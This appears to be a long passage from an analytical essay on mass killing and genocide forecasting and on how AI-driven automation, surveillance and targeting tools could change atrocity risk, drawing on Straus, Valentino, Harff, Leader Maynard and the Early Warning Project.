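Outside researchers estimate that China held a million or more Uyghurs and other Muslims in such camps. In 2022 the United Nations human rights office concluded that the detentions may amount to crimes against humanity. China rejects this and says the camps were vocational training centers, opened to fight terrorism and since closed. Several governments have called China's policies genocide, largely because of measures to prevent births, but investigators have not documented mass killing on the scale of the cases above.

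Automated surveillance in Xinjiang did not save labor overall. Adrian Zenz and James Leibold found that the region advertised more than 90,000 security jobs in about a year from 2016. Software picked out people for investigation, and the state hired large numbers of police to question, guard and transport them. By making suspects easy to find, the system may have increased the need for people to detain them. Better models and cheaper cameras could reduce the need for staff in future, especially for watching people who stay in their homes.

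The war in Gaza began after Hamas and allied groups killed about 1,200 people in Israel on October 7, 2023. By the end of 2025, Gaza's health ministry had counted more than 70,000 Palestinian deaths from the Israeli campaign, a figure that does not separate civilians from fighters. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that six Israeli intelligence officers had described a system called Lavender. They said it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike, although the army knew the system was wrong in roughly one case in ten. Some also said that, early in the war, commanders allowed strikes expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians for each low-ranking militant.

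The Israeli army denied using AI to identify terrorists. It called Lavender a database for comparing intelligence sources and said analysts must independently check whether each target is lawful. It also denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. The officers spoke anonymously, and outsiders cannot inspect the system, so these accounts remain disputed.

The legal description of Israel's campaign in Gaza as a whole is also disputed. In September 2025 a United Nations commission of inquiry concluded that Israel had committed genocide, a finding Israel rejected. South Africa has accused Israel of genocide before the International Court of Justice, where judges must decide whether Israel intended to destroy Palestinians as a group, in whole or in part. In 2024 the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister and former defense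 minister for alleged war crimes and crimes against humanity, which do not require proof of that intent. None of these legal questions depends on whether a person or a computer proposed a target.

There is better evidence that software reduced the work of choosing targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli army, said in 2023 that the army once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza, but that a new system produced 100 a day during the 2021 war. Carrying out the attacks still took many people, and Israel called up around 300,000 reservists in October 2023. A country could therefore automate the choice of targets long before it could fight without soldiers.

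The effect on responsibility is harder to measure. If the officers' accounts are accurate, an analyst could blame the software for a mistake, while its designers could answer that a human had made the decision. Browning lists the division of killing into routine tasks as one possible explanation for what Battalion 101 did, and software that puts a list of names on a screen divides the work further. But commanders, not software, set the limits on civilian deaths. The published testimony doesn't show whether the officers would have been more careful with a list that colleagues had drawn up by hand.

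### A supplier refuses the Pentagon

An AI company can also refuse, and a 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US government has tested how much refusing achieves. The Pentagon had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, under contracts that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to require that its AI contracts permit "any lawful use", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion. On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to accept, and the company refused on February 26.

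Hegseth then declared the company a supply chain risk to national security. The Pentagon canceled its contracts with Anthropic, started to remove Claude from its systems and stopped other contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the government's first measures, according to Huamani's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

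The government argues that elected leaders, not a private company, should decide how the armed forces operate. Todd Blanche, the head of the Justice Department, argued in a post quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* that "operational control" belongs to the president and the department. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon has also said it does not intend to use Claude for the disputed purposes. Anthropic says the government punished it for its views and for refusing to drop its limits.

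The courts have disagreed. In August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that the government had acted illegally to make an example of the company. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to drop Claude and buy from someone else (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel measure under another law by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved dispute could make Claude unreliable in military operations (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). The dissenting judge thought the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse expects it to agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's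 Case Next?*, 2026).

Nobody in this dispute was planning an atrocity, so it is evidence only about a supplier's leverage. Anthropic made the Pentagon's demands public and forced the Pentagon to defend them in court. Replacing Claude also took time, since the removal order allowed up to 180 days. But the military could turn to a competitor at once, and Anthropic could lose hundreds of millions of dollars or more. A supplier with rivals is closer to Buchmann's position than to Bulgaria's. Some employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, and refusal would have more effect if all the leading developers set the same limits. Even then, a government could run models that anyone can download, which their developers cannot take back.

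Microsoft faced a similar limit in September 2025, when it cut off some services to an Israeli military unit. The Guardian had reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on the company's servers. According to the newspaper, the unit had already moved the data elsewhere by the time Microsoft acted.

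## War, fear and ideology as triggers

Rulers who have enough willing helpers, or machines to replace them, still need a reason to kill. A group's poverty and weakness rarely give rulers that reason. India's roughly 200 million Dalits, who are at the bottom of the caste system, face discrimination and frequent attacks, but no Indian government has tried to exterminate them. Even most wars and upheavals pass without mass killing, as Leader Maynard (2022) notes in *Ideology and Mass Killing*.

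Mass killing usually follows a political crisis, as Harff found for genocide, but crises are much more common than mass killings. Staniland (2016), reviewing Scott Straus's *Making and Unmaking Nations*, complains that most explanations predict far too many genocides because researchers seldom study places where one could have happened but did not.

### Three explanations

The political scientist Benjamin Valentino argues that leaders choose mass killing as a means to an end, usually after concessions, resettlement or ordinary repression have failed or seem impractical. In Kalyvas's (2016) summary of the theory, small groups do the killing and need very little public support. If Valentino is right, public hatred is a poor predictor of mass killing, and a despised group is fairly safe as long as its rulers have an easier way to get what they want.

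Straus thinks a country's "founding narrative", the story its leaders have told about whom the state belongs to, matters more. In *Killing Campaigns*, a summary of his research, he explains that a severe military threat makes leaders more willing to use mass violence and the public more willing to accept it, but that their response also depends on this narrative. He would expect the same rebellion to end in genocide more often where the narrative leaves out the rebels' ethnic group.

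Leader Maynard describes mass killing as a radical form of ordinary security policy. Hardliners come to believe that a civilian population is dangerous and guilty of serious crimes, and that they have no alternative to killing it. They do not need to be pursuing a perfect society. In Myanmar, an official in a village that excluded Muslims called them violent but admitted he had never met one. On this account, mass killing becomes a serious possibility when hardliners dominate a government during a crisis, whatever the country's founding story. A story about who belongs to the nation can hardly explain one of Leader Maynard's main cases, the Allied bombing of German and Japanese cities.

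The Armenian genocide helps separate these explanations. Leader Maynard concludes that danger alone cannot explain the Ottoman leaders' decision to kill Armenians, and that their beliefs about Armenians must be part of the answer. The leaders feared that Armenians would side with Russia in the First World War, so killing them might look like a ruthless but rational precaution. But most Armenians did nothing to help Russia, the government had milder ways to protect itself, and other European empires with similar fears about minorities did not annihilate them. The argument is persuasive, although Valentino can accept much of it, since his theory concerns threats as leaders perceive them.

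Leader Maynard's theory is harder to use for prediction. Many governments call some minority a security threat, and it is easier to recognize the dangerous hardliners after they have killed than before. A fair test would also have to include the hardliners who took power in a crisis and did not kill.

### Guerrilla war

The best statistical support for Valentino's view comes from wars against guerrillas. *Draining the Sea* (Valentino, Huth and Balch-Lindsay, 2004) examined 147 wars between 1945 and 2000 and found that mass killing was significantly more likely in guerrilla wars than in other wars. The risk was higher still when the guerrillas had strong local support or seriously threatened the regime. Guerrillas often depend on civilians for food, shelter and information, and they are hard to defeat directly, so a government may attack the civilians instead.

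Guatemala's Maya had been poor and despised since the Spanish conquest. But the army committed its worst massacres of Maya villagers in the early 1980s, when it believed that their villages supported a left-wing insurgency and came to see them as part of an enemy force.

The massacres also drove many Maya to join the guerrillas, as Leader Maynard points out. Cederman et al. (2020) argue that, in general, when a state attacks an ethnic group, organizations linked to that group become more likely to take up arms, especially if the group was peaceful before. A government that attacks a group because it fears rebellion can therefore provoke one, and some of the local support that Valentino and his coauthors measured may have been a result of government violence.

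### Why some African governments held back

In *Making and Unmaking Nations*, Straus compared Rwanda and Sudan, where genocide took place, with Côte d'Ivoire, Mali and Senegal, where it could have but did not. All five governments had fought rebels who came mainly from particular ethnic groups or regions. He collected presidential speeches from 1960 to 2005 to find out what story each country's leaders told about the nation.

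After the revolution of 1959, Rwanda's leaders described the state as the property of the Hutu majority. Sudan's rulers identified their nation with Arabs and Islam. In contrast, Côte d'Ivoire's first president, Félix Houphouët-Boigny, welcomed migrants and said that land belonged to whoever farmed it. Senegal's first president, Léopold Senghor, was a Catholic who governed a mostly Muslim country and promoted pluralism. Mali's leaders spoke of a nation of many peoples with a long shared history. Leaders raised on these inclusive ideas of the nation found it harder to treat a whole ethnic group as the enemy, and easier to negotiate.

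Straus also found that some kinds of economy give leaders a reason to limit violence. Côte d'Ivoire's economy depended largely on cocoa, which farmers grew with the help of migrants from the north and from neighboring countries. Destroying those migrants would have ruined the harvest and, with it, the government's income. Sudan's government had less to lose economically. It began exporting oil in 1999, and production continued after the killing in Darfur began in 2003.

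This restraint had limits. In the 1990s Ivorian politicians began promoting a narrower idea of who was truly Ivorian, and about 3,000 people died after the president refused to accept defeat in the 2010 election. The comparison also covers only five countries, which faced unequal threats. Rwanda's rebels had advanced close to the capital in 1993, while Senegal's separatists never came near Dakar. Côte d'Ivoire also had thousands of French and United Nations troops stationed there. The founding stories probably mattered, but five cases are too few to tell how much.

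### Events that set off the killing

The same event can have very different effects. The murder of Burundi's president in 1993 led to massacres. In April 1994, his successor died in the same plane crash as Rwanda's president. The genocide then began in Rwanda, while Burundi saw little new violence. Straus (2015), in *Triggers of Mass Atrocities*, explains that Burundians did not regard their president as the target, so his death did not fit how they understood their conflict. In Rwanda, hardliners used the crash to take control of the state.

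Straus found that battlefield changes, assassinations and seizures of territory were most often followed by a large rise in killing. He chose his cases by hand, but Chesler and Verdeja (2025) found a similar pattern in *Triggers of State-Led Mass Killing*, which tested seven kinds of event in all countries from 1989 to 2017. Heavy government losses in battle and successful coups were the strongest triggers, especially in unstable autocracies. Protests generally did not trigger mass killing, though violent ones had a weak effect in autocracies.

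Disputed elections are a less reliable warning sign. Straus and a colleague found serious violence in about one in five African elections after multiparty politics returned in the early 1990s, and very little of it grew into mass killing.

### Job losses from automation and unrest

Some of the best evidence that machines can cause unrest comes from England in the 1830s. Threshing machines had taken much of farm workers' winter work, and in the "Captain Swing" riots the workers smashed them. The economists Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth found more riots in parishes that had more machines. To check that the machines were a cause, they used differences in soil, which affected where farmers adopted them. Workers rioted less where they could find other jobs, and more where they had already lost access to common land. The government hanged 19 people and shipped nearly 500 to Australia,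 a harsh response but far from a massacre.

In modern democracies the reaction has appeared mostly in elections. The political economists Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig found that western Europeans whose jobs were more exposed to industrial robots were more likely to vote for the radical right. Such votes could bring hardliners to power, but the study does not show that they lead to violence.

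Timothy Heath of the research organization RAND argues in *Could Artificial General Intelligence Adoption Start a Civil War in America?* (Small Wars Journal, 2025) that educated workers might be more dangerous to a state than farm laborers were. He draws on the researchers Peter Turchin and Jack Goldstone, who believe that states break down when living standards stagnate and too many educated people compete for too few good positions. Frustrated lawyers, officials and officers have the contacts and skills to lead a revolt. Heath reports that about 75% of past societies in this situation suffered some kind of collapse, such as a civil war or revolution. That figure may be too high, because historians recognize such a crisis more easily when a collapse followed. Heath's argument concerns AI far more capable than any that had affected American employment when he wrote.

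A few people have already turned to violence. Wilkins reports in *If AI Causes a Mass Unemployment Crisis, Will the Public Explode Into Violence?* that a 20-year-old firebombed the San Francisco estate of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Wilkins quotes the political scientist Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, who expects attackers to target researchers, local politicians and power substations instead as executives hire more guards. Such attacks would be much smaller than a rebellion, and their main political effect might be to give hardliners evidence that opponents of AI are dangerous.

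### Crises during an AI transition

None of the studies of mass killing examined an automated economy, so applying them to AI is an inference. They suggest that rulers would probably neglect people whose labor they no longer needed, as long as those people seemed harmless. The danger of mass killing would rise if these people rebelled, or if the government came to associate them with a foreign enemy.

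Mass unemployment or a contested election could start such a crisis, but judging by Chesler and Verdeja's evidence, a successful coup or a losing war would be more alarming. A race between states to build advanced AI could also lead governments to suspect domestic opponents of treason. A government that believed a rival was about to overtake it might treat people who blocked data centers as the rival's agents, much as Ottoman leaders suspected Armenians of working for Russia.

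Automation could weaken the economic restraint that Straus found in Côte d'Ivoire. A government that got its income from AI could attack part of its population without losing revenue. If saboteurs could easily cut the power to its data centers, the government would have a reason to keep the peace with people living nearby, but also a reason to fear them and move them away.

Founding stories could change too. Some states have defined their people by work, as Soviet Russia did when its 1918 constitution denied the vote to people who lived on unearned income. A country that believed it belonged to those who built it could use that belief to exclude citizens who no longer had jobs. It would have less reason to exclude them if it based membership on birth or residence.

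Surveillance might reduce one motive for massacre. *State-Committed Mass Atrocities in Civil Wars* (Uzonyi, 2026) treats uncertainty as a key factor in the escalation of violence. A government that cannot tell rebels from other villagers may attack the whole village. AI could help it find individual rebels, but it could also produce long lists of innocent suspects, as happened in Xinjiang.

### Fanatical ideology

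Some people would commit mass killings without a rebellion or war to trigger them. An essay posted on an internet forum in 2026 argues that ideological fanaticism, which it defines as complete certainty, a division of humanity into good and evil, and a willingness to use any means, is a major danger for the distant future. The essay counts fanaticism as a major cause of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800, and estimates that fanatical actors caused 69% of all deaths from mass violence in that period. It also raises the concern that an obedient AI system would carry out the wishes of someone like Stalin.

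Their totals include soldiers killed in wars such as the First World War, so they cover much more than mass killing. The authors also decided for themselves which actors counted as fanatical, and they admit that many of these decisions were uncertain. Still, Nazi Germany, Stalin's Soviet Union and Mao's China account for so many deaths that fanaticism would be important under almost any way of counting.

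The essay also reports a survey of 1,084 people in several countries. Between 11% and 14% of respondents in the United States, Britain and Pakistan answered consistently in favor of punishing evil people with extreme suffering forever, as did between 19% and 25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. The samples were small, averaging fewer than 200 people per country. Agreeing with such a statement also has no consequences for the respondent, and very few of these people would ever be in a position to act on it.

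One criticism was that the authors' reasoning was circular, because they counted only intentional deaths and then concluded that people with murderous intentions caused them. They replied that people also kill intentionally for other reasons, such as greed, which they consider the main motive in Leopold II's Congo. An Indonesian sociologist objected that worldviews that seem reasonable can be just as deadly. In 1965 and 1966, anti-communists in Indonesia killed between 500,000 and a million people, with support from the United States. The authors blamed fanatical anti-communism and said that liberal democracies had betrayed their own principles. Another reader answered that communists make the same excuse for communist regimes. This objection is fair, because if every atrocity is blamed on fanaticism, no atrocity could count as evidence against the explanation.

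Others doubted that anyone could be trusted to decide which beliefs are fanatical, and preferred to make all rulers accountable to the people they affect. This would also protect people from rulers who kill out of fear or greed.

Leader Maynard's research suggests that fanatics have seldom been enough to carry out atrocities on their own. Most perpetrators are neither devoted believers nor completely indifferent, and some go along with an ideology they privately reject because everyone around them acts as if it were true. Fanatics therefore had to win over or pressure many people who did not fully share their beliefs. If AI replaced those people, a few fanatics could do far more by themselves. They would endanger even completely powerless people, because fanatics do not need a material reason to kill.

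### Neglect and confinement

Rulers are more likely to neglect a group than to kill it when they neither need nor fear it and think someone else should pay for its survival. In the summer of 1847, during Ireland's potato famine, government soup kitchens fed about three million people a day. Few officials wanted to exterminate the Irish poor, but the British government then closed the kitchens, although it had shown that it could feed people, and left most of the cost of relief to Irish taxpayers. Many landlords evicted tenants who could not pay rent. About a million people died between 1845 and 1852.

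Confinement is more likely when a government fears a group but feels secure enough to control it. After Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941, the United States forced about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them citizens, into camps. Like the Ottoman government, it suspected a minority of helping a foreign enemy. But it did not face invasion of the mainland or the collapse of the state, and its courts and elections still functioned. In Hawaii, which Japan had bombed, the authorities held fewer than 2,000 of nearly 160,000 people of Japanese descent, partly because the islands' economy depended on their work. AI could remove that protection by doing the work instead.

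Confinement can also kill. Downes's *Draining the Sea by Filling the Graves* examines how Britain used indiscriminate violence against civilians to defeat Boer guerrillas in South Africa between 1899 and 1902. British troops burned farms and moved civilians into camps, where disease and hunger killed about 28,000 Boers, mostly children, and at least 14,000 black Africans. Conditions in the Boer camps improved after the campaigner Emily Hobhouse publicized them in Britain.

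Governments have more often turned from confinement or expulsion to killing when they feared defeat, or when they had nowhere to send people they already regarded as enemies. Automated guards and surveillance would make confinement cheaper, which would give a secure government even less reason to kill but would do less to restrain one that believed it was losing a war.

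## How atrocity forecasts are made and how accurate they are

Despised minorities, unchecked rulers and frightened governments are all far more common than mass killing, so forecasters try to pick out the few countries where it is likely to begin. Some look for a sequence of events like the one that preceded past genocides. Others use statistics to compare every country with those where mass killing has started before.

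### Stanton's ten stages

Gregory Stanton, the founder of the campaign group Genocide Watch, describes the best-known sequence of stages leading to genocide in *Ten Stages of Genocide*. Milard and Smith (2021) explain each stage in *How AI can either exacerbate or prevent genocides*. People divide society into "us" and "them" (classification), attach names or symbols to the groups (symbolization) and take rights away from one of them (discrimination). Propaganda likens that group to animals or disease (dehumanization). A state or militia trains and arms special units (organization), extremists drive the groups further apart (polarization), leaders plan the killing (preparation), and officials identify and isolate the victims (persecution). The last two stages are extermination and denial.

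The stages work well as a checklist because they draw attention to abuses long before anyone dies and suggest a response to each. They are less useful for forecasting. Milard and Smith note that the stages need not come in order and may overlap, so we can't infer how close a country is to the ninth stage from the fact that it has reached the sixth. The scheme also doesn't specify how long the process takes. Myanmar's citizenship law excluded the Rohingya in 1982, about 35 years before the army's campaign of mass killing.

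Many countries go through several of Stanton's stages without reaching extermination. Under apartheid, South Africa classified everyone by race, made black people carry passes, denied them the vote and forced millions from their homes, but apartheid ended with a negotiated election in 1994. His scheme describes how genocides developed but gives no figure for how often the early stages lead to the later ones. To find that out, researchers also have to study countries where genocide did not follow.

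### Harff's six risk factors

Statistical forecasters do this by collecting data on many countries and looking for conditions that were more common shortly before mass killings than at other times. A standard method, logistic regression, turns those conditions into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

Each x is a fact about a country, such as its infant mortality rate, and each b is the weight given to that fact. The constant a sets the risk when every x is zero. A computer finds the weights that best fit past events. Forecasters then enter the latest data for each country and rank the countries by estimated risk.

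Harff used this method in her 2003 study of 126 civil wars and regime collapses. She left out stable countries because she wanted to know why some crises end in genocide and others do not. The table shows how much each of her six risk factors multiplied the odds of genocide.

| Risk factor | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Autocratic government | 3.40 |
| An earlier genocide or politicide since 1955 | 3.39 |
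| Little trade with other countries | 2.58 |
| Rulers drawn mainly from an ethnic minority | 2.56 |
| Rulers whose ideology justifies persecuting or eliminating a group | 2.55 |
| More wars and regime crises in the previous 15 years | 1.70 |

The figures for trade and past crises compare a country at the 25th percentile with one at the 75th. A country in crisis with none of these risk factors had a 2.8% probability of genocide, or odds of about 1 to 35. Autocracy alone raised the probability to 9%. Multiplying the 1 to 35 odds by all six numbers gives odds of more than 9 to 1, a probability of about 90%. In 2001, Iraq was the only country with all six risk factors.

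Harff's model correctly classified 26 of the 35 crises that led to genocide (74%) and 66 of the 91 that did not, for an overall accuracy of 73%. Always predicting "no genocide" would have been right in 72% of cases but would have missed every genocide. Harff attributed five of the model's nine misses to the timing of events or data. For example, it missed Chile in 1973 because it used data from 1972, when Chile was still a democracy. She calculated that counting these five as successes would raise the accuracy for genocides to 89%. But a forecaster in 1972 would not have known that a coup was coming, so 74% is the fairer figure.

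Hazlett's *New Lessons Learned?* (2011) found more serious problems. Harff had used data from the year before the killing for crises that ended in genocide, and from around the start of the crisis for the others. Nobody can identify the year before a genocide in advance, and the model never had to distinguish it from earlier years of the same crisis. Also, 28% of her cases ended in genocide, but fewer than 3.5% of all crisis years were followed by one. Anyone who read her probabilities as the risk for the coming year would therefore expect about eight times too many genocides, so Iraq's 90% was not a forecast for 2002.

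When Hazlett used data from before each crisis began, autocracy, ideology and low trade remained strong predictors, but minority rule and an earlier genocide no longer predicted the outcome. This weakens the evidence that minority regimes are especially dangerous.

### Testing forecasts on later years

Harff's 74% also measures only how well her model fitted the cases she used to build it. With enough variables, a researcher can fit almost any set of past events, partly by picking up coincidences that will not recur. This is called overfitting. To detect it, forecasters build a model on earlier years and test it on later ones without changing the weights. A model that relied on coincidences in the earlier data will be less accurate on the later data.

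Goldsmith, Butcher and colleagues (2013), in *Forecasting the onset of genocide and politicide*, applied this test to every country, including those not in crisis. They first estimated each country's risk of political instability from data such as elections, assassinations and conflicts in neighboring countries, then used this estimate and other data to calculate the risk of genocide. They built the model on data up to 1987 and tested it on 1988 to 2003, when 11 new genocides and politicides began. AIIA's slides *Genocide Forecasting* (2016) list these cases, from Burundi in 1988 to Sudan in 2003.

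Goldsmith and his coauthors correctly forecast ten of the 11 genocides. They also correctly classified 79.2% of the years in which no genocide began in a given country, but gave false alarms for the remaining years, about a fifth of the total. In a world of 150 countries, that would be around 30 false alarms every year. When they flagged only the 5% of countries at highest risk each year, they caught six of the 11 genocides.

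Forecasting events that have not yet happened is a stricter test than predicting past events left out of a model, because researchers already know how the past events turned out, and this can influence which variables they try. In August 2012 Goldsmith's team published a list of the 15 countries most at risk between 2011 and 2015, using data up to 2010. Goldsmith and Butcher (2017), in *Genocide Forecasting*, checked the list against three records. It included 33% of the cases that prompted United Nations warnings, 44% of those that Genocide Watch classified as extermination and 50% of the genocides and politicides in the standard dataset. These rates are lower than in the historical test, even though the list covered a larger share of countries and allowed five years for a case to occur.

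The 2012 list's greatest success was ranking the Central African Republic first. The International Crisis Group, which monitors conflicts, began to express serious concern about the country only after a coup in 2013. The list was less useful as a warning about Syria and Libya, where large-scale violence had already broken out in 2011.

### The Early Warning Project

The Early Warning Project forecasts mass killing instead of genocide, partly because there are more cases to learn from (*Why We Assess Risks of Mass Killing Rather Than Genocide*). It estimates the chance that a new episode will begin within two calendar years. Myanmar's army is already killing civilians, so the country's score, the highest for 2025–26, is the chance that another armed group starts a mass killing or that an existing perpetrator targets a new group of victims. The project also excludes most killing across borders,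 which, according to its *Countries at Risk for Intrastate Mass Killing 2024–25* (2024), rules out Russian attacks on civilians in Ukraine and the killing of civilians in the war between Israel and Hamas.

The Early Warning Project bases its ranking on a record of all mass killings by governments since 1960 and by other armed groups since 1989, and on more than 30 facts about each country from public sources, according to its *Methodology*. The strongest predictors include a large population, past mass killing, high infant mortality, a coup attempt in the last five years, many battle deaths, and political killings that the country's leaders approve. The project leaves out hate speech because nobody has reliable figures for all countries over several decades. It also avoids measures that researchers might score differently because they know a mass killing followed.

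With so many variables and so few mass killings, ordinary logistic regression would overfit. The project therefore uses a version called elastic net, which penalizes large weights and so shrinks the weights of less useful variables, some of them to zero. This reduces overfitting, but the results can still be unstable. South Sudan rose from 86th place to 18th in one year, mostly because of minor changes to the model, while its data hardly changed.

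The project chose a two-year period because governments need time to analyze a risk and act on it, and because more mass killings begin in two years than in one, which makes them easier to forecast. But the data arrive late. The 2025–26 forecast used data from 2024, and the project's *Summary Handout* (2025) is dated December 15, 2025, almost halfway through the forecast period.

*Accuracy of Our Forecasting Model* reports a test of the project's 2020 model. Researchers calculated what the model would have forecast in each year from 1994 and compared the results with the 33 mass killings that began. Of these, 21 (64%) began in countries the model ranked among the 30 at highest risk. About 85% of the time, a case that preceded a mass killing had a higher score than a case that did not. Three of the 12 misses, including both mass killings that began in Syria, occurred because data were missing.

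The model's ranking of countries was more reliable than its percentages. In the test, its estimates averaged 3% for countries where no mass killing followed. But mass killings followed at most 1.6% of the 4,169 estimates, even counting each of the 33 killings in two overlapping forecasts. The model therefore seems to have overstated the risk by nearly a factor of two, possibly because it was trained partly on data from the Cold War and its aftermath, when mass killings began more often. The average estimate in the 2024–25 edition was 1.6%.

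### What India's 7.5% means

The December 2025 edition ranked India fourth of 168 countries, with a 7.5% risk of a new mass killing by the end of 2026, as The Wire reported. The three countries ranked higher all had ongoing mass killings. If the estimates are accurate, about three in every 40 countries with India's score will see a new mass killing within the two years, so India will most likely not see one.

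The estimate covers killings by rebels or militias as well as by the army, and it does not identify the likely killers or victims. It also does not measure the risk to an individual Indian. India may rank high partly because it has more than 1.4 billion people. The threshold for a mass killing is 1,000 deaths, which is a much smaller share of India's population than of a small country's.

We also can't tell from the estimate what would make India safer. On the project's website, users can change a country's data and see a new estimate. In the 2024–25 edition, Bangladesh's estimated risk rose from 4.9% to 8% if a user assumed that its leaders had begun to approve systematic political killings. But the project warns that its variables are not necessarily causes. For example, countries that have not accepted a particular human rights protocol have a higher estimated risk, but persuading them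 to accept it might not prevent any killing.

If no new mass killing begins in India by the end of 2026, that would not show that the 7.5% estimate was wrong. Researchers can check such an estimate only by looking at many similar ones together. A 7.5% risk also becomes serious if it persists. A country that faced that risk in each of ten consecutive two-year periods would have a 54% chance of at least one new mass killing over the 20 years, assuming the periods were independent.

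### Why 28 false alarms can be acceptable

Even a very good forecast of a rare event produces mostly false alarms. Suppose, using invented numbers, that mass killings begin in two of 168 countries and a list of 30 high-risk countries includes both. The other 28 countries on the list are false alarms.

| | Mass killing begins | No mass killing begins | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the list | 2 | 28 | 30 |
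| Not on the list | 0 | 138 | 138 |

The list includes both countries that have mass killings, but its other 28 warnings are false alarms. If we count each listed country as a prediction of mass killing, the forecasters are right about 140 of 168 countries, or 83%. A forecaster who predicted no mass killings anywhere would be right about 166, or 99%, but the forecast would be useless because it would miss both countries that have them.

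The list is still useful because a country on it has a 6.7% chance of mass killing, compared with 1.2% for a country picked at random. An agency with enough staff to study 30 countries would include both of the dangerous ones by using the list. If it picked 30 at random, it would have less than a one-in-five chance of including each one.

Real lists do worse than this. When the Early Warning Project counted every score of 4% or more as a warning, its model caught 71% of new mass killings but raised about 20 false alarms for each one. A high score is still a good enough reason to investigate a country, because a closer look at 20 safe countries does little harm compared with missing a massacre. It is not a good enough reason for sanctions or military action, which would do great harm if used against all 20.

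Some false alarms may also be disasters that someone prevented. Harff's model put Indonesia at high risk in 1997, and she believes that only international intervention in East Timor stopped the killing there from resuming after the 1999 independence vote. Her view is plausible, but forecasters cannot excuse all their errors this way. The Early Warning Project's model put Sierra Leone's risk above 10% every year from 1994 to 2003, but no new mass killing began. Nobody can tell whether the country was lucky, received help in time or was never at such high risk.

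### From warning to action

Better forecasts alone would not prevent mass killings. The Early Warning Project cites the violence against the Rohingya in Myanmar and the conflicts in South Sudan and Ethiopia as cases where warnings did not prompt enough early action. Governments do have some formal ways to use the forecasts. For example, the Global Fragility Act, a 2019 American law, names the project's ranking as one source for deciding which unstable countries to prioritize.

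Officials can easily put off acting on a statistical warning. A minister may learn that a country has perhaps one chance in 13 of a disaster within two years, but not where it would happen or whom it would threaten, and other crises are already under way. Risk scores also change slowly. The Early Warning Project's model typically identifies dangerous periods of about five years, so officials cannot use it to decide when to act. Hazlett found that the conditions that help predict whether a crisis will lead to genocide differ from those that help predict when. Officials therefore need both a long-term ranking and people who watch for sudden changes, such as a coup or a wave of killings.

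### Low scores for rich democracies

Rich democracies rank near the bottom of these lists. Harff wrote that full democracies have "virtually no risk" because they rarely collapse, and the Early Warning Project's *Ranking of All Countries* describes the lowest estimates as "virtually indistinguishable from 0".

Genocide Watch reports on such countries anyway. Its *Country Report* (Monks, 2026) describes the severe marginalization of Irish Travellers, a traditionally nomadic minority of about 33,000 people. In *Persecution of Transgender People in the United States*, also for Genocide Watch, Harris (2026) sees early warning signs of genocide in efforts to exclude transgender Americans from public life. *Experts Warn U.S. in Early Stages of Genocide Against Trans Americans* (Bragman, 2026) quotes similar warnings from genocide scholars, including two former presidents of their international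 association. Yet the United States is not among the Early Warning Project's 30 highest-risk countries.

These assessments conflict less than they appear to, because a government can persecute a group without killing 1,000 of its members. But the phrase "early stages of genocide" implies that later stages are likely to follow, which the stage scheme alone cannot establish. The Kofi Annan Foundation's *Electoral Vulnerability Index 2025-2026* (2025) similarly distinguishes violence by severity, giving the United States a 74% chance of election violence but less than a 2% chance of severe violence.

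A low risk score for a rich democracy is reassuring but less certain than it looks, because a record without mass killings cannot prove that the risk is zero. Suppose 25 such countries had each gone 60 years without a mass killing at home, or 1,500 country-years in all. By a statistical rule of thumb, an event that has never happened in n trials probably has a true probability below 3/n, which here is 0.2% a year for each country. At that upper limit, there would be about a 5% chance each year of a mass killing in at least one of the 25.

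The score also assumes that the country will remain a democracy. Harff's model missed the danger in Chile in 1972, a year before the army seized power and began killing left-wing opponents. Davidson and his coauthors fear that AI could make such coups possible in countries where they have long seemed unthinkable. If that happened, an annual forecast using the previous year's data would miss the danger there too.

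### Conditions outside the data

All of these forecasts assume that the conditions that preceded past mass killings will also precede future ones. The Early Warning Project's data begin in 1960, and since then every government has needed many people to work, pay taxes and serve in its forces, and every mass killing has needed human participants. Statistics cannot show the effect of changing a condition that has never changed in the data. In the formula above, such a condition gets no weight of its own, and its effect becomes part of the constant a.

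The list of variables for 2025–26 includes no measure of how much rulers depend on their people's labor or how many soldiers they need. It also omits oil income, the closest historical substitute. Adding such measures would help only a little, because no country has come near the point where rulers need almost nobody, and a forecaster would have to extend a trend far beyond any case on record.

Mortgage lenders in the United States made a similar mistake before 2008. They estimated the risk of default largely from years when house prices rarely fell nationwide. When prices did fall nationwide, far more borrowers defaulted than lenders had expected.

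AI could also make some familiar signs misleading. Many battle deaths are a warning sign in the Early Warning Project's model, but an army of drones might lose few soldiers while endangering more civilians. Low infant mortality usually indicates a capable state at peace, but a rich automated state would probably have it too, even if it planned to harm its citizens. These are inferences about how the model would behave. The model might also overstate the risk if AI helped governments prevent civil wars.

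The Early Warning Project retrains its model every year on the latest data, but new mass killings are so rare that the model would take a long time to learn a new pattern. If automated states were more dangerous than earlier ones, the data could show this only after several of them had committed mass killings.

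## Warning indicators for an AI transition

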